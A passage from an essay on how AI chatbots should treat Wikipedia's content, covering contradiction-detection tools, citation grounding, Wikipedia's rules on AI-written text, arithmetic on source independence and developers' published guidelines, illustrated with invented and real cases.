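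Given one contradictory and one consistent statement from the test half of this set, CLAIRE would score the contradictory one higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That result used GPT-4o, so a current model may well do better. CLAIRE often confused people who shared a name, and it sometimes treated rounding as a contradiction. It could also flag "Alice believes Earth is flat" as conflicting with "Bob believes Earth is round", although both can be true. This resembles GPT-4's mistake about the Obama advertisement. A checker that confuses reporting a view with endorsing it will wrongly flag articles whose editors carefully attributed disputed claims.

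The contradictions also affect tests that use Wikipedia as an answer key. In FEVEROUS, a fact-checking test, 7.3% of the claims marked as supported by Wikipedia conflicted with something else in Wikipedia. A model that relied on a different Wikipedia article could lose points on such a claim.

CLAIRE seems more useful as an assistant. Eight experienced editors found 64.7% more contradictions per hour with it than with their usual tools, though the researchers had picked articles they knew contained several.

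The researchers' estimates imply that English Wikipedia contains about 2.4 billion statements. If CLAIRE checked them all and flagged 44 of every 700, volunteers would have about 150 million flags to review, nearly half of them false alarms. At 6.5 minutes each, that would take about 16 million hours. Editors would have to start with widely read or disputed articles.

### Checking the footnotes

A claim can be consistent with the rest of Wikipedia and still lack support from its source. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) examined 1,500 articles about people, covering nearly 50,000 claims in introductions and 100,000 in the main text. About 20% of the claims in introductions had no support in the rest of the article. In the main text, about 27% of the claims checked had no support in the cited sources that software could download.

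An unsupported claim isn't necessarily false, because an editor may have taken it from a book or a paywalled article. Such software reads only web pages, so it also misses some of the worst errors. For example, it would not have checked the Polish book behind English Wikipedia's false account of the Białka killings.

Some tools look for missing footnotes instead. In September 2025, more than 550,000 English articles had at least one "citation needed" tag. *Multilingual Reference Need Assessment System for Wikipedia* (2026) presents an open model, tested on ten language editions, that flags sentences in need of a reference. The model is meant mainly for outside organizations that reuse Wikipedia's text, which could include AI developers. But a check for missing footnotes would also have missed the false claim in the Białka article, because that claim had a footnote.

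A footnote can also cite a real source on the wrong subject. The Taiwanese news report by 林承志 (2026), *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, describes AI-written passages in an article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. The passages cited real German and French documents that were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism. A Wikipedia volunteer has built an AI tool to catch mismatches between claims and sources, but it also makes mistakes.

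Sage Ross of Wiki Education, a nonprofit that helps university classes write for Wikipedia, sees the same weakness in text that models write. In a discussion summarized in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), he said that current models can get facts right and suggest relevant sources, but that linking a specific claim to a specific source "is where AI usually completely breaks ...". A model that checks text has an easier job than one that writes it, since it receives both the sentence and the source, but developers should test it before relying on it.

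### A slant that passes every check

Suppose the Port Ellery article cites only newspapers that blamed the dockworkers. Its tone is calm, every sentence matches its footnote, and editors used the same newspapers for every related article. A model checking for loaded words, contradictions or unsupported claims would find nothing wrong, even if half the country's newspapers had blamed the police.

Deletions such as the removal of AGRA's evaluation would escape too, unless another Wikipedia article happened to mention the program's missed targets.

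To find this kind of slant, a model would have to look for sources without starting from the article's footnotes, then decide which ones to trust. If it used only sources that Wikipedia's editors accept, it would inherit the rulings it was supposed to check, but if it counted every website equally, it would give weight to outlets that invent stories. A reasonable approach would be to compare the article with these sources twice, with and without the ones editors have rejected, and report whether the apparent slant changes.

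Comparing language editions could also help, and would have exposed the Croatian article on Jasenovac. Semnani and colleagues searched only in English and left such comparisons for later work.

### What Wikipedia's rules allow

English Wikipedia lets editors use models to look for errors, but mostly not to write. Willison (2025) quotes a November 2025 guideline that told editors not to generate new articles from scratch with language models. On March 20, 2026, editors adopted a stricter rule that also covers existing articles. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* says that reports about model-written text had been overwhelming volunteers. Adair (2026) reported in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and Quartz gives the vote as 40 to 2. The rule is a guideline, so editors may occasionally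 make exceptions, though press reports often call it a policy.

Under the guideline's two exceptions, editors may use a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing or to translate articles from other languages. The version quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) warns that a model can change a text's meaning so that the cited sources no longer support it. GPT-4's rewrites of the Java sentence show how easily this can happen.

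An editor could therefore use CLAIRE to find Costa's wrong age and correct it by hand, but couldn't paste in GPT-4's version of someone else's sentence. German Wikipedia's rules are more explicit. Its editors banned model-written articles in February 2026, with almost two-thirds in favor, but allowed AI-assisted error detection, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*.

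Jimmy Wales takes a similar position. In June 2026 he told the news agency AFP that Wikipedia would not let AI edit directly because "you can't really trust it enough" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). But he thought AI agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss.

Who uses a tool may matter as much as how accurate it is. Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, interviewed 16 editors who had used language models for their edits. Other volunteers generally responded well to contributions from the experienced editors but often rejected those from newcomers. The newcomers had to judge a model's output before they had learned Wikipedia's rules. They would face the same difficulty with a list of possible contradictions.

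### How much of Wikipedia's text comes from models

Models have already influenced some of the text they might be asked to check. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates their impact at about 1% in certain categories of articles. The share is probably higher among new articles. According to Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, an AI-text detector flagged 178 (5.8%) of the 3,078 articles created through the organization's programs since 2022. None of the flagged articles dated from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, which suggests that false alarms were rare.

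By comparison, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages contained AI-generated text in August 2026. The studies used different measures and periods, but AI-generated text is probably much less common on Wikipedia than on the web as a whole.

Even a small share complicates the study of inheritance, because an editor can now paste a chatbot's wording, and the judgment in it, into Wikipedia. Rozado could largely rule this out for his 2022 copy of Wikipedia, but a researcher who finds that a model matches a 2026 article can't. The article's revision history would show whether the matching wording was there before ChatGPT's release.

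## Defer, audit or diversify: what should a model do with Wikipedia's verdict?

A chatbot that looks up a Wikipedia article can defer to the article by repeating its claims, audit it by checking those claims against the sources in the footnotes, or diversify by weighing it with other sources. Developers choose among these policies, deliberately or not, when they train a model and write its instructions.

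Large technology companies have relied on Wikipedia this way before. Prospect magazine recounts that in 2018 YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, planned to put fact checks from Wikipedia next to videos about conspiracy theories.

### The case for deferring

Someone who wants models to defer could argue:

1. On most questions, Wikipedia is more reliable than a model's unaided judgment.
2. Wikipedia's process is public, and anyone can correct its mistakes.
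3. A developer who overrides Wikipedia replaces the result of that process with a private judgment.
4. A model should therefore adopt Wikipedia's verdict.

Philosophers were debating whether people should trust Wikipedia long before today's chatbots existed. In *Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia*, Fallis (2008) argued that they mostly should. He thought the anonymity of Wikipedia's writers didn't matter much, because general encyclopedias rarely name the author of each entry either, and readers trust the process that produced it. He considered Wikipedia's process fairly reliable, partly because of a 2005 study in *Nature* that compared its science articles with those in *Encyclopædia Britannica*. Reviewers found four serious errors in each encyclopedia, along with 162 smaller errors and omissions in Wikipedia and 123 in *Britannica*.

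Magnus (2009), in *On Trusting Wikipedia*, found in the same data that Wikipedia's articles varied widely. More of its articles than Britannica's had no errors, but two were worse than Britannica's worst. He concluded that it is a mistake to ask for one verdict on Wikipedia as a whole. The data are now two decades old, but the point about variation still holds. Even a low average error rate would not have helped someone reading the Croatian article on Jasenovac.

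Even if Wikipedia beats a model's unaided judgment on average, that may therefore be a poor basis for a rule that covers every article. Unaided judgment is also the wrong comparison. Fallis argued that we should compare Wikipedia with whatever people would use if it didn't exist, which in 2008 meant the websites that a search engine happened to return. By the same reasoning, we should compare deferring to Wikipedia with what a current chatbot could do instead, which includes searching the web and reading the footnotes. Wikipedia could easily be more reliable than a model's memory but less reliable than a model that has read the sources.

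Fallis pointed out that an article's entire editing history is public, so readers can see who dissented and which arguments won. A model that defers to Wikipedia ignores that history and accepts the article's wording. Errors can also last despite being open to correction, as a false story about a Warsaw death camp did for 15 years. In a 2009 issue of the philosophy journal Episteme, Larry Sanger argued that the most persistent and aggressive people who follow an article limit how good it can get (summarized for The Signpost in Ross 2009, *Philosophers analyze Wikipedia as a knowledge source*). If he is right, deferring is riskiest on subjects that a few determined editors care about and hardly anyone else does.

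The worry about private judgment is the best part of the argument for deferring to Wikipedia. If a company quietly rewrote Wikipedia's account of a war for hundreds of millions of users, those users would have no talk page on which to object. But deferring also requires private judgments. The developer has to pick a language edition and a date, and decide what counts as a verdict, since many sentences are there only because nobody has challenged them. A developer could also publish its reasons for departing from Wikipedia. The worry is therefore a good reason to make overrides public, but it doesn't rule them out.

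The philosopher Bermejo Luque distinguishes whether consulting Wikipedia is a sensible way to learn something from whether its content is sound. The argument for deferring conflates these two questions. A model can consult Wikipedia first on nearly every subject without adopting its conclusion on any particular one.

### Can a reader tell good articles from bad ones?

Deferring would be safer if a model could recognize the bad articles and defer only to the rest. Magnus listed five ways people judge claims they find online and argued that Wikipedia interferes with all of them to some extent.

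People judge a claim by its publisher, its writing and its plausibility, but these cues are less useful on Wikipedia. Its contributors vary so much that its name tells readers little about a claim. Volunteers fix the grammar of articles they know nothing about, so clean writing is weak evidence of accuracy. Other readers have already deleted the absurd claims, so the falsehoods that remain sound plausible.

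Magnus illustrated the last problem with a hypothetical example that used deliberately pessimistic numbers. Contributors add 1,000 claims, of which 900 are false. Editors delete 95% of the false claims because they are implausible, and none of the true ones. That leaves 100 true claims and 45 false ones, so nearly a third of the surviving claims are false but sound reasonable.

Fallis had already replied to an earlier version of this complaint. Studies of websites found that spelling and grammar mistakes don't predict inaccuracy, so readers lose little when editors remove them. He conceded that removing implausible claims deprives some readers of a warning, but it also protects readers who would have believed those claims. That is a fair defense of Wikipedia's existence, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to believe a particular sentence.

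People also test a source on points they already know. If a physicist's website gets the familiar parts right, they trust the rest more. This works less well on Wikipedia, where other readers with the same knowledge have probably corrected the familiar parts already, so the accuracy of those parts is weak evidence that the obscure ones are right. It works even worse for a language model, because some of what the model knows came from Wikipedia, and an article can match its memory on a point where both are wrong.

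Magnus's remaining method is to see whether other sources agree, which is the idea behind diversifying.

### The case for auditing

An auditor starts from Wikipedia's own rule that every claim should rest on a published source:

1. A model can read the sources that an article cites.
2. Where the article and its sources conflict, the sources are better evidence.
3. The model can recognize such conflicts without its own slant deciding the result.
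4. A model should therefore check the article and follow the sources where they differ.

Reading the sources is much more practical for a model than for a person. Magnus thought readers would rarely look up a cited source that wasn't online, because doing so would defeat the convenience of using Wikipedia. A model can open a dozen web pages in seconds, though it still can't access many books and paywalled articles.

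A model can also reasonably prefer the cited sources to Wikipedia's verdict, with a few exceptions. For example, sometimes a cited newspaper report is out of date and editors have corrected its mistake in the article without saying so. Wikipedia's rules don't really permit that, but readers are better off for it.

A model that audits Wikipedia can misjudge which claims conflict and change true ones to false. Suppose Wikipedia is right about 90 claims in 100, and the model fixes six of the ten errors. If it also wrongly "corrects" 5% of the true claims, it spoils 4.5 of them, and 91.5 claims end up right. If it spoils 10%, only 87 end up right, fewer than if it had left the article alone.

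In general, if *p* is the share of claims that are right, *d* the share of errors that the model fixes, and *f* the share of true claims that it spoils, auditing improves accuracy only when

(1 − *p*) × *d* > *p* × *f*

If Wikipedia is right 90% of the time and an auditor fixes 60% of its errors, the auditor must wrongly change fewer than 6.7% of the correct claims to improve accuracy overall. If Wikipedia is right 99% of the time, that limit falls to 0.6%, so an auditor can more easily make a good article worse. Nearly half of the contradictions flagged by the program CLAIRE were false alarms, so a model should usually report a conflict instead of silently replacing Wikipedia's version with its own.

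An audit can also introduce a slant without adding any errors. Suppose Wikipedia's coverage of the Port Ellery riot contains ten mistakes that flatter the strikers and ten that flatter the police. A model that tends to favor strikers treats the pro-police claims as suspicious, so it checks 80% of them and 20% of the pro-striker claims, and corrects every mistake it finds. That leaves two mistakes that flatter the police and eight that flatter the strikers.

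The model has halved the errors, and anyone who reviewed its corrections would find all of them justified. But the original errors roughly canceled out, and the remaining ones favor one side. To prevent this, the developer has to keep the model from choosing what to check, by having it audit every claim in an article or a random sample of the claims. Developers can also test for this bias by swapping the two sides' names and seeing whether the model checks different sentences.

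To notice what the editors left out, an auditor also needs sources from beyond the footnotes.

### The case for diversifying

The reasoning here is the same as for getting a second opinion from a doctor:

1. Every source makes mistakes.
2. Sources that make different mistakes expose one another's.
3. Sources that are independent of Wikipedia exist on most questions.
4. A model should therefore weigh Wikipedia's verdict together with theirs.

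The first two claims are sound. But as Magnus observed, a second doctor who relies on the same faulty test will confirm the first one's mistake, leaving the patient more confident but no better informed. How much diversifying helps depends on how independent the sources are, as some arithmetic shows.

A model with no evidence on a yes-or-no question, such as whether a police inquiry blamed the strikers, should start at even odds, or 1 to 1. Suppose Wikipedia answers such questions correctly 90% of the time. If its answer is yes, the odds become 0.9 to 0.1, or 9 to 1, which is 90% confidence.

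A second source agrees with Wikipedia that the answer is yes. When its answer comes from independent research, it is right 80% of the time. The updated odds of yes are the previous odds multiplied by the probability that the source would agree with Wikipedia if the answer were yes, divided by the probability that it would agree if the answer were no.

If the second source never copies Wikipedia, those probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The first is four times the second, so the odds rise from 9:1 to 36:1, which gives a confidence of 36/37, or about 97%.

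If it copies Wikipedia half the time, it always agrees when it copies, whether Wikipedia is right or wrong:

- If yes is true, it agrees with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.
- If yes is false, it agrees with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

Dividing 0.9 by 0.6 gives 1.5, so the odds rise only to 13.5 to 1, a probability of 93%. If the source always copies, it would agree whether or not the verdict is right, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay at 9 to 1.

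| How often the second source copies | Chance of agreeing if yes is true | Chance of agreeing if yes is false | Odds after it agrees | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.8 | 0.2 | 36 to 1 | 97% |
| Half the time | 0.9 | 0.6 | 13.5 to 1 | 93% |
| Always | 1 | 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% |

Ten sites that always copy Wikipedia would also leave the model's confidence at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If the model treated just two of them as independent sources, it would multiply those odds by 4 twice and reach 144 to 1, a confidence of over 99%, even though all the evidence came from Wikipedia.

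When the half-copying source contradicts Wikipedia, however, it can't have been copying, so its answer counts in full. The odds fall from 9:1 to 2.25:1, or 69%, the same as if it never copied. A model should therefore pay more attention when an encyclopedia with a lot of borrowed text, such as Grokipedia, contradicts Wikipedia than when it agrees.

The hard part in practice is estimating how often a source copies Wikipedia. Fallis used the philosopher Alvin Goldman's term "non-discriminating reflectors" for websites that reproduce Wikipedia regardless of its accuracy, and thought people could spot a word-for-word copy fairly easily. Magnus was less confident, because a page copied a year ago may no longer match the current article, and people also restate Wikipedia's claims in their own words on their own sites. He warned that it is easy to overcount any claim that has been in Wikipedia for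 a long time. Language models make copying even harder to detect because they can reword a whole encyclopedia.

Diversifying also has to avoid false balance, because adding weak sources does a lot of harm if the model merely lists them without weighing their reliability. Suppose the source that says no is right 55% of the time. Weighed correctly, its disagreement does little harm, lowering the model's confidence from 90% to 88%. But a chatbot that gave both sources equal time would leave its user thinking the question was open, when the evidence still favored yes by more than seven to one.

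The percentages in these examples are invented, and no one has measured Wikipedia's reliability on contested topics in a way that would supply real ones. The arithmetic also works only if the question has a right answer, and some disputes on Wikipedia don't have one.

### What developers and governments prescribe

AI companies' written rules for contested questions resemble Wikipedia's in some respects. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on model behavior, models should answer factual questions using reliable sources and emphasize the positions with the strongest scientific support (OpenAI, 2025). Where there are several significant views, models should give each one attention in proportion to its "level of acceptance and evidential support". They should avoid false neutrality when no valid opposing view exists.

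This is close to Wikipedia's due weight rule, except that OpenAI asks its models to consider both acceptance and evidence, while Wikipedia's editors aren't supposed to weigh the evidence themselves. If a widely accepted view had weak evidence, a Wikipedia editor would have to give it plenty of space, but an OpenAI model would have some license to give it less, which leaves room for auditing. The passage doesn't specify which sources are reliable, so it neither requires nor discourages following Wikipedia.

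OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say the company updated the Model Spec on August 18, 2026, partly to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises. The notes mention no change to the rule about proportion, though they also refer to small unspecified edits. How a model handles premises affects whether it repeats Wikipedia's judgments. Someone might ask, "Why did the dockworkers start the Port Ellery riot?" A model that defers to a Wikipedia article blaming the dockworkers would accept the premise and explain their motives. A model that had read the union's account would first point out that the blame is disputed.

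Anthropic wants Claude to be accurate on every topic, to prefer neutral terms to politically loaded ones, and to try to represent multiple perspectives where "empirical or moral consensus" is lacking. Its constitution for Claude, quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*, also tells the model to "err on the side of providing balanced information on political questions". Businesses that build products on Claude can turn this off, and *Claude's Constitution* (2026) gives the example of one that provides one-sided material for debate practice.

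Anthropic's rules suggest that Claude should use sources besides Wikipedia when there is no consensus. They could also lead Claude to avoid relying on a Wikipedia article's title for its wording. If editors settle on "riot" and half the press uses "unrest", a preference for neutral terms is a reason to mention both. But the rules don't define whose consensus counts, which is what the editors of the Gaza article disagree about.

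xAI's instructions for Grok have been more suspicious of established sources. The version it published in July 2025 told Grok to look for sources representing all parties on current events and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. Wikipedia's political articles depend heavily on newspapers, so a model following this instruction would have a reason to discount them. Looking for all parties' sources is a kind of diversifying, but the instruction gives little help with false balance, because a party to a dispute can always produce a source.

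In July 2025, Donald Trump signed an executive order requiring US federal agencies to buy only language models that met two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Models had to put historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information was incomplete or contradictory. Developers could not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user had asked for them or could readily see them.

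The order regulated what agencies bought, so it did not directly govern what a public chatbot tells other users. But it would have put a supplier that relied on Wikipedia in an awkward position. A model that always followed Wikipedia's ratings of news sources could look partisan to people who consider them a blacklist of conservative outlets, while one that always overrode them could look just as partisan to everyone else. The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty helps, because the model could report that reliable sources conflict, but someone still has to decide which sources are reliable.

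All of these rules depend on a word such as "reliable", "consensus" or "biased" that the developer or the model has to interpret. Wikipedia's editors have at least argued in public about what such words mean for particular newspapers. The rules also describe aims more than actual behavior. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

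### A fact, a label and a life

None of the three policies is best for every question, as we can see from how each would handle the age of the Earth, the word "genocide" and the past of a little-known official.

Wikipedia gives the Earth's age as about 4.5 billion years, and a model should repeat that figure. Geologists agree on it, many people watch the article, and editors have long practice in keeping fringe claims out. Auditing could hardly improve such an article and could easily damage it, because it would make the article more accurate only if the model spoiled fewer than one true claim in 100. Diversifying would be harmless if the model consulted geology textbooks. If it searched for every party's view, it would find creationist websites that put the age at about 6,000 years, and ignoring them would require enough knowledge of geology.

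Deferring also makes the least difference here, since a model that had never seen Wikipedia would give the same answer from other books. Simson Garfinkel wrote that truth on Wikipedia is "received truth: the consensus view of a subject", in an article summarized in MIT Technology Review's *The Privilege of Being Wrong* (2008). He meant this as a limitation, and it is one for a scientist with a new result, but someone who wants to know the age of the Earth should get the consensus view.

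A model that deferred to English Wikipedia on whether Israel committed genocide in Gaza would have stopped attributing the charge to others and started stating it as fact when the article did. Its users would never learn that the editors disagreed about the change.

Auditing wouldn't settle the matter either. A model that checked the footnotes would find, for example, that a UN commission did conclude that Israel had committed genocide. The citation would be accurate, but the model still couldn't tell from it whether to state the conclusion in its own voice. Adding sources and combining them arithmetically wouldn't resolve this, because the dispute is largely over whose judgment counts.

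Diversifying is still the best policy here, but the purpose is to report who holds each position rather than to raise accuracy from 90% to 97%. The model should include the court and say that it has not yet ruled. To avoid false balance, it should also describe how many people hold each position and how qualified they are. OpenAI's Model Spec has its models state clearly that genocide is wrong, which is easy, but that rule doesn't determine which events are genocides.

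Imagine a five-sentence Wikipedia article on the man who ran Port Ellery's harbor in 2014. It says that a court convicted him of bribery, and it cites a local newspaper. Deferring to this article is dangerous because the accusation could be false. Wikipedia's most famous error was a false accusation in a biography. In 2005, someone anonymously edited the article on the journalist John Seigenthaler to connect him with the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. As Fallis noted, the claim stayed up for more than four months.

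Magnus measured how quickly editors catch falsehoods by inserting small ones into biographies of philosophers and removing any that remained after 48 hours. By then, editors had corrected or flagged 10 of 28 (36%). His count allowed for the fact that an editor who discovers one falsehood often undoes everything else from the same account. In an earlier test by Alex Halavais, editors removed all 13 false claims within three hours, after someone noticed that they came from one account. Someone who inserts only one false claim has a much better chance of going undetected.

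The experiment is old and small, and it doesn't show how long the other 18 would have lasted. Wikipedia also has stricter rules about living people now. But the experiment does show that an article can be wrong when a chatbot reads it, even if editors would have fixed it by the end of the week.

Fallis argued that errors in obscure articles do less harm because, although fewer people check those articles, fewer people also read them. This is less reassuring if a chatbot repeats an error about the harbormaster to a prospective employer who would never have visited the article. Even without a chatbot, having few readers doesn't reduce the harm to him if one of them is deciding whether to hire him.

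Diversifying may not help, because most of the other pages about an obscure person could be copies or summaries of the Wikipedia article. The model might find four sites that mention the conviction and still have only one source. Auditing works much better because the claim is specific and has a single footnote, which the model can open and search for the word "convicted". If the newspaper reported only that police had questioned him, the model should write only that or leave the matter out. If it can't open the footnote, it shouldn't repeat the accusation.

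A model could also check the article's history, as Magnus recommended to human readers. A bribery claim that someone without an account added yesterday deserves more suspicion than one that has survived for years. This check would catch many short-lived fibs, but a false claim can persist because nobody looked. A model that accepted any claim more than a month old would have accepted the false one about Seigenthaler.

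A model has to classify a question before it can pick the right policy, and its slant can bias that step too. It might treat a finding as settled when the finding fits its slant and as disputed when it doesn't. Developers could test for this with findings that have strong scientific support but different political opponents. For example, scientists broadly agree that humans are warming the climate and that approved genetically modified foods are as safe to eat as conventional ones. A model that repeats Wikipedia on the first but collects perspectives on the second isn't choosing its policy by the state of the evidence.
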